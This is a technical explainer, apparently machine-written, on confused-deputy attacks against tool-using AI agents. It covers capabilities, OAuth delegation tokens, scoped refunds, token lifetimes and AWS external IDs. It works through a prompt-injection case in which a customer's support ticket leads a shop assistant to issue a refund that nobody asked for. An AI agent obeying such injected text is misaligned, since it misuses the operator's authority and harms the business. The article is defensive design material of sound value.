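# Confused-deputy attacks on AI agents that use tools: delegated tokens, checks on tool calls, and the separation of retrieval from answering

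## What a confused deputy is, and why a language model with tools can be one

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into misusing its own. The attacker sends the program a request, and the program carries it out with its own rights, so the attacker does not need to break into the program or steal its password. The program looks like a legitimate caller to the database or operating system behind it.

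The confused-deputy fault is about fifty years old. It matters again because companies now connect language models to tools. A model that reads e-mail, queries a customer database and issues payments has rights that most of the people writing to it do not have. Engineers have proposed putting the protection in the credential that the model's software carries, in a check on each action before it runs, or in a separation between the parts that read, act and answer. Which of these can work depends on exactly what goes wrong, and the first account of the fault, a story about a compiler, is still the clearest.

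### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The incident had happened about eleven years earlier, and Hardy says he changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler write statistics to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", and the operating system then let it write to any file in SYSX.

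The company's billing records were in the same directory, in the file (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's home files license and allowed the request, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

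Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse to write to SYSX, because the directory had not been named when the programmers wrote the code, and because someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A ban on writing to (SYSX)BILL would protect that file but leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file.

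In his diagnosis, the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The license was meant for writing the statistics, and the customer's authority, which came with the command that started the compiler, was meant for writing the debugging output. When the compiler requested a file, it gave only the file's name, and the request succeeded if either source covered it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use.

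Tymshare fixed the problem by adding a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before opening a file. When it used the customer's authority, a request for (SYSX)BILL failed. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority other than access to files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the idea, and the changes affected more than one part of the system.

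Hardy came to prefer a design based on capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. Each customer gives the compiler another capability, which it uses to write the debugging output where the customer wants it. The compiler doesn't handle file names, and the operating system doesn't look up permissions. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so can't pass one to the compiler. Hardy, by then senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability system called KeyKOS, reports that such systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent conventional ones, though he gives no figures.

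### Ambient authority and the case against access lists

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the compiler's problem ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The program's rights apply to whatever it names, and it never specifies which right it is using or for whom. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if it deems the person in front of it worthy. When a program opens a file in Unix, for example, it supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

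Most operating systems record rights in access lists, where each file carries a list of who may use it. A program therefore needs a separate way to name the file it wants. Miller and colleagues locate the danger in this separation, because the system can combine a name supplied by one party with a right supplied by another. In a capability system, nobody can name a thing to the deputy without also passing the right to it, so this common form of the attack cannot occur.

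Two conditions follow, which Mark Miller (2009) spelled out in a dispute about web standards. A permission should count towards a request only if the sender has it and chooses to include it. The compiler's request met the first condition, because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. It failed the second, because the operating system applied that permission without the compiler choosing to include it, to a request that should have been refused.

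In the same dispute, Tyler Close (2009) gave an example with three parties. A photo site and a printing site both keep their files with one storage service. To print a photo, the photo site asks the printing site for a destination, receives the address of a new file, and tells the storage service to copy the photo there. A malicious printing site can instead send the address of another photo that belongs to the same user. The photo site passes this address on, the storage service confirms that the photo site may write there, and the copy overwrites that photo. Ian Hickson objected that the photo site should not have trusted an address from outside. Close asked what check it could have made, since the address was well formed and pointed to a place where the photo site was allowed to write.

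His paper *ACLs Don't* (2009) generalizes the example, arguing that access lists cannot give correct decisions once more than two principals take part, because information needed for the decision is lost as messages pass from one to the next. A principal is a person, program or service whose rights an administrator can state, limit and log. In the example, the storage service can identify the photo site as the sender of the request but cannot detect that the printing site chose the address.

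The deputy also cannot always make up for this by looking up the other party's permissions itself. Policy or even law, such as the American rules on health data, may forbid the deputy to know them, as Alan Karp points out in a reply to Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026) on a mailing list for capability researchers.

Jerry Leichter, whom Bill Frantz (2015) quotes in a mailing-list exchange about *Capability Myths Demolished*, praised the paper but thought that it "cheats a bit" because it extends the capability model to counter claims that access lists can do something capabilities cannot. Its treatment of revocation is open to that complaint. Nobody can take a capability back, so the owner gives out a capability to a forwarding object and later disables that object. But this technique dates from 1974 and working systems used it, so it was not invented just to support the paper's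 argument.

Miller and colleagues concede a limit that matters more here. Removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but does not guarantee one. Capabilities protect a deputy as long as it uses each one for its intended purpose. A program that tries all its capabilities until one works can be confused in the same way as the compiler.

### Two attacks on one shop assistant

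An AI agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model produces only text, but some of that text takes the form of a tool call: the name of a tool and its arguments, in a fixed structure, which the surrounding software then executes. For the order database or the payment service to accept the call, the software presents an access token, a credential that proves what its bearer may do. The result comes back as more text, and the model produces its next step. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this step as

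a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

The model samples its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory. Anything a tool fetches from outside becomes part of that record, so it influences the next action just as the user's words do.

Suppose a shop has an assistant that answers questions on a public help page, reads support tickets and order records, and can issue refunds. The assistant serves every customer, so its token covers every order.

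Mallory, a customer, asks the assistant for Ana's order, which the assistant has a right to see but Mallory does not. If the order database checks only the assistant's token, it returns the record, and the assistant passes Ana's purchases and address on to Mallory. In this *excess-authority case*, the agent uses its own right on behalf of a requester (the principal it is currently working for) who lacks that right. This is almost exactly what happened in the Tymshare incident, with an order number instead of a file name.

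The other attack goes through a member of staff. Ben asks the assistant for a summary of the day's tickets. One ticket, from Mallory, contains a line telling the assistant to pay her a refund. The model reads that line and emits a refund call. Every credential is valid, because Ben may issue refunds and the assistant may issue them for him, but Ben asked only for a summary. In this *injected-instruction case*, the requester has the right, and a third party's text directs its use. Security people call the technique prompt injection, which means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

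Siu and colleagues state the excess-authority case as a formula. They write R for the set of permissions, as pairs of who and what. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a target such that

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everybody's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query. In the shop example, Mallory corresponds to the employee and Ana's order to the salaries.

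The paper makes a small mistake in classifying the attack as a breach of "source authorization". Its formula for that property requires only that an instruction come from an authenticated source or serve the task, so an instruction from a logged-in Mallory passes. The part of the definition that would stop the call is "data isolation", which requires a permission in R from the source of every argument to its destination. Under either classification, the remedy is to look up the requester's permission as well as the agent's.

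Prompt injection through outside content, which is defined separately, occurs when an agent follows instructions from at least one unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. Both conditions are necessary. A website recipe that says to bake at 350°F is also an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but a cooking assistant should follow it. Mallory's ticket meets both conditions because she is not the user in Ben's session and a refund does not help produce the summary.

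The two definitions require very different checks. A system can test for excess authority by looking up the requester's permissions in a table, provided that it knows who the requester is. To test for injection, it must judge which text the model acted on and whether the action served the task. Siu and colleagues treat both judgements as "oracles", ideal functions that real systems can only approximate, for instance with a second language model as judge.

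### A dispute over the word

By this account Mallory's ticket is not a confused-deputy attack, but others use the term for exactly this kind of attack. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), proposed in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection in general be treated as the exploitation of a confusable deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also defines the confused deputy by injected content, and summarizes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Silent Egress* (2026) also applies the term to injection, but distinguishes the traditional case, in which it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, from the case of an agent, in which it is unclear what that principal intended.

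Karp gives newcomers a similar working definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Ana's order fits this definition directly, and the refund also fits if Mallory's choice of payee counts as designating a resource.

Most of the disagreement is about whose rights to check. Siu and colleagues check Ben's, since he started the task, and find none missing. Anyone who treats Mallory as the real source of the refund request checks hers, and then the formula holds, because the assistant has the right to issue refunds and she does not. The broad usage is closer to the spirit of Hardy's story, but the narrow one has the practical advantage of separating attacks where the software can identify whose request it is handling from attacks where it cannot. When Mallory types on the help page, the shop can check her rights, but when her words arrive inside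 a ticket during Ben's session, the order system can identify only Ben and his assistant, because nothing in the refund call shows that she had a part in it.

David C cares more about how deputies differ than about the label. He starts with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the input to the database separately from the command, so that the engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. This works because a database engine treats commands and stored values as different kinds of thing. A language model has no such built-in distinction, because it predicts the next token (roughly, the next piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritise some instructions, mark passages as data, or scan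 for suspicious phrases, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

He therefore concludes that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, as the compiler was, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" and its operators can only make attacks rarer and less harmful. He advises them to rely on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, such as a rule that lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may be a poor use of a language model.

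He argues from how models work that prompt injection "may never" have the kind of fix that SQL injection has. His wording is cautious, and the argument doesn't prove that a future model couldn't resist injection. It also applies only to the model, and he recommends putting the safeguards in the system around it. Hardy similarly left the compiler's purpose alone and changed what the operating system gave it to work with.

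### What carries over when the attacker steers the decisions

Part of Hardy's remedy works almost unchanged for the excess-authority case, even when the deputy is a language model. He made the customer supply the right to use a file along with its name. If the shop's assistant can open order records only with a right that comes from the requester, Mallory's request for Ana's order fails because she has no such right to give, however she phrases the request and even if the model wrongly accepts it. One modern way to do this is with a delegation token, an access token that names both the requester and the agent acting for them.

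The rest of the remedy relied on the deputy to use each right for its proper purpose. Hardy could assume it would, because the compiler's code was fixed. It wrote statistics to the statistics file on every run, no customer could change that, and the attacker supplied only a name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists how agents differ: the procedure that decides depends on the prompt and is probabilistic, the authority is spread over a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document, an e-mail or a tool's response instead of as an explicit call. The first and last differences undermine Hardy's assumption, because Mallory's ticket is part of the input to the procedure that chooses which right to use.

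*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* examined what capabilities can and cannot do in such a situation, years before anyone connected language models to payment tools. In it, Rajani, Garg and Rezk model a small programming language in which privileged code runs alongside an attacker's code. A program counts as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every memory location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker's code doesn't affect the final value there, so there is no attack, or the attacker could have written that value directly, so the attacker doesn't need a deputy.

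Capabilities stop the attack on Hardy's compiler under this definition, because the attacker would have to hand over a reference to the protected file and cannot get one. But the paper also gives examples of programs in which capabilities fail. In one, privileged code copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into one the attacker can't. The attacker supplies the contents without ever naming the target, much as in an SQL injection through a web server. In another, privileged code writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. In both programs, the deputy holds its capability legitimately, but the attacker influences what the deputy writes with it.

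Ben's summary contains both faults, because the ticket can supply the payee and the amount and can also determine whether a refund happens at all. It is worse than the toy program in one respect, because an attacker can use any call that the agent's tools accept, rather than only the branches that a conventional program's programmers wrote.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities do suffice under one restriction, which is roughly that privileged code never obtains a capability to anything the attacker wants but could not write directly. They call the restriction very strong and say it makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. In the shop, a session that reads Mallory's ticket would have no right to issue refunds. A session that only summarizes the ticket doesn't need that right, but an assistant meant to read complaints and refund the justified ones could not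 do its job without it.

Their alternative is to track provenance by labeling every value with the least trusted source that influenced it and refusing to write values with a low label to a protected place. A simpler version tracks only direct copying, so it misses the attack through the branch. The full version also tracks what influences which branch the program takes, and it prevents every attack in their model. Applied strictly to a language model, though, it would give a low label to everything the model produces after reading the ticket, since nobody can rule out that the ticket influenced it. They allow one exception, which they call endorsement, where a programmer declares that a piece of privileged code is meant to act on outside influence. The compiler needed this too, because a customer's source file legitimately affects the size of the customer's bill.

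Current designs that bring capabilities to agents add further checks to cover the gap. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine issues a token for a proposed tool call and binds it to one action, one resource, one session and a limited number of uses. The model has to declare what the call is for, but the engine does not trust the declaration, because a model under Mallory's influence can declare anything. The engine also checks where the arguments came from. A value that appears in the task instruction passes, but a value that the policy requires to come from trusted context fails if it appears only in retrieved text. *Agent libOS* (2026) adds a ceiling on what each task may do, because capabilities determine whether a program may request an operation, but not whether the operation belongs to the task. For Ben's request, the ceiling would allow only reading tickets, so the refund call would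 fail even though Ben's credentials are valid. Someone has to set that ceiling before the model reads what Mallory wrote.

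## Giving the agent the requester's own rights through short-lived tokens

In the shop example, Mallory can read Ana's order because the assistant presents the same token to the order database no matter who is asking. That token belongs to a service account, which a company creates for a program instead of a person. Many people who write digital identity standards see the shared account itself as the flaw. They want each call to use a token that carries the rights of the person the agent is serving and expires within minutes.

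*AI-Auth* (2026) is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, a user has to delegate authority to the agent, and services use the user's context to decide on requests and keep it in their audit records. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives companies a fuller framework. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff of Amazon, Google and IBM.

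### What is wrong with shared and borrowed accounts

Some agents have no service account and log in as a human. In March 2026 a community group of the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains sign-in standards for the web, described the practice to the American standards institute NIST. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks this practice above any new technical exploit as a threat. The group reports private equity firms whose assistants read e-mail and documents under a partner's login while working on acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims under a human adjuster's login. The logs then attribute everything the agent does to the human. Rate limits and anomaly detection also work less well, because both assume that each credential belongs to one actor with steady habits. The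 group gives no counts, so it is hard to say how common the practice is.

An agent logged in as Ben has no more rights than Ben, but nobody can tell its actions from his. An agent with a service account is easy to tell apart from Ben, but it may have rights he lacks. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* (2026) warns that when several agents share a service account, companies can't establish which agent did something and under whose authority. The coalition's framework therefore gives every agent a small baseline of its own permissions and, separately, the rights it exercises on behalf of someone else.

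The approach is attractive because it depends so little on the model. Mallory doesn't need an injected instruction to get Ana's order. She can just ask for it, and an assistant that resists every known injection may still answer, since its job is to answer questions about orders. The OpenID Foundation group also warns that an agent with excessive privileges would not be safe even if it resisted injection perfectly. Once the request identifies Mallory as the requester, the order database only has to check whether she owns the order.

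The approach also lets the assistant specify whose authority a request uses, which Hardy's compiler could not do, by attaching to each call a token that identifies Mallory as the requester. Companies already run most of the necessary systems, including login servers, policy engines and audit logs, and CoSAI wants them to extend these instead of building a parallel system for agents.

### Token exchange, step by step

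The machinery in question is mostly OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another service without handing over a password. In OAuth an *authorization server* issues the access tokens. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how software can trade tokens it already holds for a new one that suits the next call. The document is also known by its number, RFC 8693. For the shop it works like this:

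1. Mallory logs in. The assistant's software receives a token that identifies her, which will serve as the *subject token*.
2. The software also holds a token that identifies the assistant, the *actor token*.
3. It sends both to the authorization server, and states which service it wants to call (the audience) and what it wants to do there (the scope).
4. The server authenticates the software, validates both tokens and applies the shop's policy on who may act for whom. Mallory's token can carry a field called "may_act", which identifies the assistant as a permitted representative.
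5. If the server agrees, it issues a new token, and the software attaches that token to its call to the order service.

The model takes no part in any of this. It emits a call with an order number, and the software around it handles the credentials. Decoded, the new token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer:mallory",
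  "act": { "sub": "agent:shop-assistant" },
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

Each field is a *claim*. The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the one service that should accept it. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies Mallory, and "act" (actor) identifies the assistant that represents her. The scope permits reading orders. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds since 1970. They are 300 seconds apart, so the token works for five minutes. The server signs the whole token so that the order service can detect any change.

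A token with both "sub" and "act" expresses *delegation*, in which the assistant keeps its own identity and acts as Mallory's representative. If the software sends only the subject token, the server can issue only a token for *impersonation*, with Mallory in the "sub" claim and no actor. The order service then can't distinguish the assistant from Mallory. Jones and colleagues allow both kinds of token and let the authorization server decide whether to issue one that names both parties, so a company can fully adopt token exchange and still have agents that are indistinguishable from their users.

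Impersonation would be enough to protect Ana's order, because a token that stands for Mallory gives no access to anything that belongs to Ana. Delegation also records the assistant separately in the logs and lets the shop give the assistant fewer rights than the customer has. For instance, the shop can let Mallory change her delivery address on the website but forbid the assistant to change anyone's. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues for moving from impersonation to delegation on these grounds of accountability and risk.

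The format is not fully settled. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token, or to record an actor's type. So one service may not recognise how another marks an agent.

### The intersection rule, and Mallory's request

Token exchange tells a service who is involved, but not how to combine their rights. Jones and colleagues have the service consider the token's main claims and the current actor, and leave the policy to whoever runs the system. The identity camp's answer is that a call needs permission from every side. CoSAI has services enforce the agent's scopes and the user's scopes together, and recommends rights that cover only the task at hand. Written as sets of permitted operations on particular objects, the rule is

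effective rights = requester's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

An operation is allowed only if the requester may perform it, the assistant may perform it, and the task covers it. Suppose Mallory's order is number 5208 and Ana's is 4471. Mallory may read order 5208. The assistant may read and refund any order. The task, answering a question on the help page, covers reading any order but not refunds. Reading order 5208 is the only operation that meets all three conditions, so Mallory can't use the assistant to read Ana's order.

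Mallory now asks for order 4471. She may claim to be Ana, or say that the manager has approved the request, and the model may believe her. The model emits a call to fetch the order, and the software attaches the token. The order service verifies the token's signature, audience and expiry time, and confirms that the scope "orders.read" covers the operation. It then looks up the order's owner, Ana, and refuses the request because she doesn't match the "sub" claim. Mallory's story makes no difference because the "sub" claim came from her login, not from the conversation.

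The refusal depends on that last lookup. A service that checked only the scope would have accepted the valid delegation token and returned Ana's record, because "orders.read" doesn't specify which orders. A similar vulnerability arises if the tool accepts a customer number as an argument and uses it instead of the "sub" claim, because the model writes the arguments and Mallory can influence what it writes. If the help page doesn't require customers to log in, the service has no requester to check, so the only safe choice is to give anonymous visitors no access to orders.

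CoSAI's sample policy for an agent that pays invoices applies the rule in a more realistic form. The agent may make a payment only if it has the role of invoice agent, the user has the role of accounts analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70.

The rule is harder to apply in Ben's case. Ben and the agent both have the right to issue the refund that Mallory's ticket demands, so only the task's rights can exclude it. They do exclude it if Ben asks for a summary, provided that someone defined that task as reading tickets. But Ben typed his request in ordinary language, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies translating such requests into permissions as an open problem. An instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal, and there is no widely adopted vocabulary for turning it into limits that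 a server can enforce. If Ben asks the assistant to handle the tickets and refund the justified ones, all three sets of rights include refunds, so the rule does not block the one Mallory's ticket demands.

### Scopes that name an order and an amount

OAuth scopes are arguably too coarse. A scope is traditionally a short label such as "email.send", which doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the reason. The problem can get worse when software requests one token for several services, because Jones and colleagues interpret this as a request for every listed scope at every listed service. A program that wants to read at one service and write at another must therefore request two tokens to avoid asking for both permissions at both services.

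An extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, or RFC 9396, replaces the label with a structured description, and CoSAI recommends it for agents. Suppose Ben has decided to refund 40 euros on order 5208 and tells the assistant to do it. The token for the payment service could contain this claim:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "order-5208",
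  "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "40.00" }
}]
```

If a ticket then causes the model to request a refund of 400 euros, or a refund for a different order, the payment service rejects the request, even though Ben's own rights would cover both. A credential can do no more than this to protect against injected instructions. The scheme takes real work at each service, because the shop has to define what "refund" means and which fields it takes, and the payment service has to check every call against that definition.

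A detailed token protects Ben only if Mallory didn't choose the values in it. In this example, Ben chose them. But if the assistant reads Mallory's ticket first and then requests a token for whatever refund seems appropriate, the order number and amount may come from her, and the payment service will enforce them. *AgentCap* had to track the origin of arguments for the same reason.

### Stolen tokens: keys and lifetimes

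Most access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds a copy can use it. Copies turn up in log files, error reports and the memory of crashed programs. One countermeasure is to bind the token to a cryptographic key. In DPoP (RFC 9449), the agent's software creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it shows to the authorization server. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every call, the software sends a short signed statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The receiving service verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token can't produce the signature, and a copied statement can't be reused for a different address. South notes that the OpenID Foundation's security profile for banking and other high-risk services already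 requires tokens tied to their sender, by DPoP or a related method.

The other countermeasure is to make tokens expire quickly. CoSAI recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegation tokens, and the OpenID Foundation group wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. But members of that group have found tokens with four-month lifetimes that companies had stored for their agents to use.

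The difference is easy to work out. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a thirty-day token lives 8,640 times as long as a five-minute one. A thief who steals a token the moment it is issued, and can make one request per second, gets the following:

| Lifetime of the token | Requests before it expires |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds (the length in one of Jones and colleagues' examples) | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 300 |
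| 30 days | 2,592,000 |
| 4 months (about 120 days) | 10,368,000 |

On average, a thief gets the token halfway through its life, which halves all the figures but leaves their ratio unchanged. Many thieves are slower, though. Someone who finds a token in yesterday's log can't use it if it lasted five minutes, but can use a thirty-day token for about 29 more days. The damage also depends on what the token gives access to. Mallory's token gives access only to Mallory's orders for as long as it lasts, while the assistant's old service token would let the thief read 300 different customers' orders in five minutes.

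Srinivasan and Rao (2026), in *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI*, mention an agent integration that gave an attacker access to more than 700 companies' Salesforce environments, which hold customer records, for ten days in 2025 without setting off an alert. An attacker with only a five-minute token would have had to steal a new one every five minutes to keep access that long, using 2,880 tokens in all.

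Neither countermeasure helps when the attacker doesn't steal the token. Mallory's ticket leads the model to make a refund call during Ben's session, perhaps twenty seconds after the software obtained the token. The token is valid for another 280 seconds, and the call takes less than one. The software sends the call itself, so it signs with the correct private key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that proof that the sender holds a key does not prove that the model chose the tool for an authorized purpose.

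This kind of misuse can also continue for the whole session, even though each token expires after five minutes. If Ben works for eight hours and the software renews the token whenever it expires, the session uses 96 tokens, and a ticket that stays in the model's context can influence calls made with any of them.

South considers time-based expiry a poor fit for fast agents and proposes limiting the number of operations instead. An advertising agent that receives one instruction to reallocate a budget may make hundreds of calls within seconds, so even a one-minute token permits a great deal. A token good for three refunds of at most 40 euros each limits the loss to 120 euros, regardless of who steers the model or how quickly it works, though Mallory can still get that amount.

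### Jobs with nobody logged in

Suppose Ben schedules a report on late orders for three o'clock every morning. Nobody is logged in at that hour, so the software has no fresh subject token to exchange. Companies want agents for much work of this sort, and the identity view has the most trouble with it. South concedes that existing OAuth methods suit an agent that works inside one organisation while its user waits, but fall short for agents that work asynchronously or across organisations.

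The shop could give the assistant its own rights, which CoSAI allows. This is reasonable if the job is fixed and the rights are narrow, such as reading delivery dates. But if the report Ben later reads covers orders he isn't allowed to see, the assistant has again used its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The shop would have to check the report's contents against Ben's rights before sending it.

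Alternatively, Ben can leave a long-lived delegation. Jones and colleagues allow the server to issue a longer-lived credential when a program must work after the user has left. But Ben's rights may change in the meantime. He may move to another department, or cancel the project for which he wanted the report. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this authorization decay, and notes that an expiry date addresses only part of the problem, since a token can remain valid after its task is finished. It can also expire in the middle of a task, when nobody is there to renew it. A careful organization would look up Ben's current rights at three o'clock each morning instead of relying on those he had when he scheduled the job.

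The software can ask Ben to approve the occasional sensitive step on his phone. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets it send the request through the authorization server and continue with other work until he answers. The request can include a message describing the action. Ordinary code should compose this message from the actual arguments, because a model that has read Mallory's ticket might describe her refund as routine. South recommends CIBA for risky actions but expects people to approve by reflex if agents ask too often. In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) published a draft on what a system should do when its policy can't allow an action yet because an approval or consent is missing.

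An agent that serves a group has several requesters, whose rights may differ. If Ben asks the assistant about Ana's order in a chat channel, his token permits the lookup, but everyone in the channel can read the answer, including a trainee who may not see customer data. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents, and advises that an agent's permissions should match those of the people who will see its output. Applied strictly, this would limit the agent to data that every member of the channel is allowed to see, which leaves less and less as the channel grows.

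### Refresh tokens and the load on the token service

With five-minute tokens alone, Ben would have to log in every five minutes. OAuth avoids this with a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that the software exchanges for new access tokens. This seems to remove the benefit of short-lived tokens, because a thief with a thirty-day refresh token can obtain 8,640 five-minute access tokens one after another and is as well off as with a single thirty-day token.

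Short lifetimes still offer some protection. Software sends an access token to every service it calls but sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, so the refresh token can leak from fewer places. If the shop discovers the theft, the server can also refuse the next renewal, and the thief's access ends when the current token expires, within five minutes. A service that validates a thirty-day token only by its signature and date would continue to accept it. Short tokens therefore allow fast revocation, but they don't protect against a theft that nobody notices.

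Token exchange needs no refresh token while the user is present. Jones and colleagues say that a server will typically not issue one when it exchanges one temporary credential for another, and they reserve it for cases such as Ben's night job. They also warn that an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking Ben's login therefore does not automatically cancel the tokens that the assistant obtained with it, which work until they expire. This is harmless if the tokens last five minutes, but it would be a serious gap if they lasted thirty days.

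Frequent token exchanges also add load to the authorization server and delay the agent, as South acknowledges. The load and delay depend mainly on whether the software reuses each token until it expires. Suppose the shop has 10,000 active sessions that each call three services. If the software reuses five-minute tokens, the server handles 30,000 exchanges every 300 seconds, or 100 per second. With one-minute tokens, it handles 500 per second. If every session makes one call per second and gets a new token for each call, the server handles 10,000 exchanges per second, and each call waits for an extra network request. The shop might therefore reserve single-use tokens for refunds and let the assistant read orders with a token that lasts a few minutes.

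Short-lived tokens also reduce reliability, because every agent loses its access within five minutes when the authorization server fails. CoSAI accepts this for the more capable agents. Their gateways must refuse requests they can't check, and the company must have a fallback ready, such as handing the work to a person. Some newer token formats let a holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting the server, which matters most when agents delegate to other agents.

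### Whether an agent needs an identity of its own

A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why the assistant needs an identity. The assistant is client software, and OAuth has always given such software an identifier. Mallory's request failed because of the "sub" claim, and would have failed even without an "act" claim.

The shop will sometimes want to treat the agent differently from the person. If the agent has its own identity, the shop can block it when it misbehaves without locking out every customer who uses it. If a hundred addresses change overnight, the shop can tell from its logs whether customers or software changed them. The OpenID Foundation group calls distinct identities for agents its most important recommendation, mainly for the sake of logs. An ordinary client identifier often isn't enough. South describes connectors that let any program register itself and receive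 an identifier, with no link to a developer or company accountable for it.

An agent also needs a credential to prove its identity before it can obtain its first token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the bootstrap paradox and recommends separating that credential from the authority to act. The credential, typically issued by the hosting platform, establishes only which program is running. The server grants the authority to act after checking the user and the requested call. If the first credential were enough to obtain a token for any customer, the shop would in effect still be using a shared service account. Token exchange avoids this as long as the server requires a genuine subject token, because the assistant can't produce one for Ana unless she has logged in. The server should also authenticate the assistant because otherwise, as Jones and colleagues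 point out, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others.

For high-risk agents, CoSAI would also tie the identity to a signed record of the code and model. If someone swaps the model, the agent fails verification and loses access to its most consequential actions. This helps against tampering but does little to predict what an untampered agent will do, since an assistant that has read Mallory's ticket runs the same code and model as one that hasn't. An agent's reach can also grow without any change to its code, for instance when an agent that could only read a calendar gains access to e-mail or payments. The review recommends a new approval whenever the tools change.

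The framework isn't entirely consistent about how far to separate agents. It describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share one service account with a label for the group, but later recommends that companies eliminate shared accounts as their first step. A crew that only searches public help pages may not need separate accounts. If one agent in a crew can issue refunds, however, the shared account gives every other member the same right, and the shop can't tell which agent issued a given refund.

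## Shared client identities and forwarded tokens in tool connectors

When the agents in a crew share an account, the confused-deputy problem stays inside one company, but a connector that links many customers to an outside service can spread it between companies, because it uses one identity there for unrelated customers. Cloud vendors faced this problem before they had agents to connect, and their remedy also applies to connectors for agents.

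### A vendor in many customers' accounts

The usual example comes from *The confused deputy problem*, part of the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. An invented vendor, Example Corp, monitors cloud spending for many AWS customers. Each customer creates a *role* in its own account. A role is a set of permissions that an outsider can take on for a limited time. The customer lists Example Corp as the permitted outsider and gives it the role's name.

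Suppose the shop does this, and Mallory also signs up with Example Corp but enters the name of the shop's role instead of one of her own. Role names aren't secret, and she can often guess them. Example Corp asks AWS for temporary credentials for that role, AWS confirms that the request comes from Example Corp, and Mallory receives a report on the shop's account. Like Hardy's compiler, Example Corp used a right it got from one party to act on a name supplied by another.

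The remedy is an *external ID*. Example Corp assigns each customer an identifier, say 12345 for the shop and 67890 for Mallory. The shop adds a condition to its role so that AWS grants access only if the request includes 12345. Example Corp's software always sends the identifier of the customer it is working for, so when Mallory enters the shop's role name again, the request includes 67890 and AWS refuses it.

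AWS doesn't treat the external ID as a secret. Mallory may learn that the shop's ID is 12345, but this doesn't help her unless she can make Example Corp send it. The vendor must therefore choose each customer's ID and never accept one from a customer. AWS also advises vendors to try to assume each new role without the external ID. If that works, the customer has left out the condition that requires it, and the vendor shouldn't store the role until the customer adds the condition.

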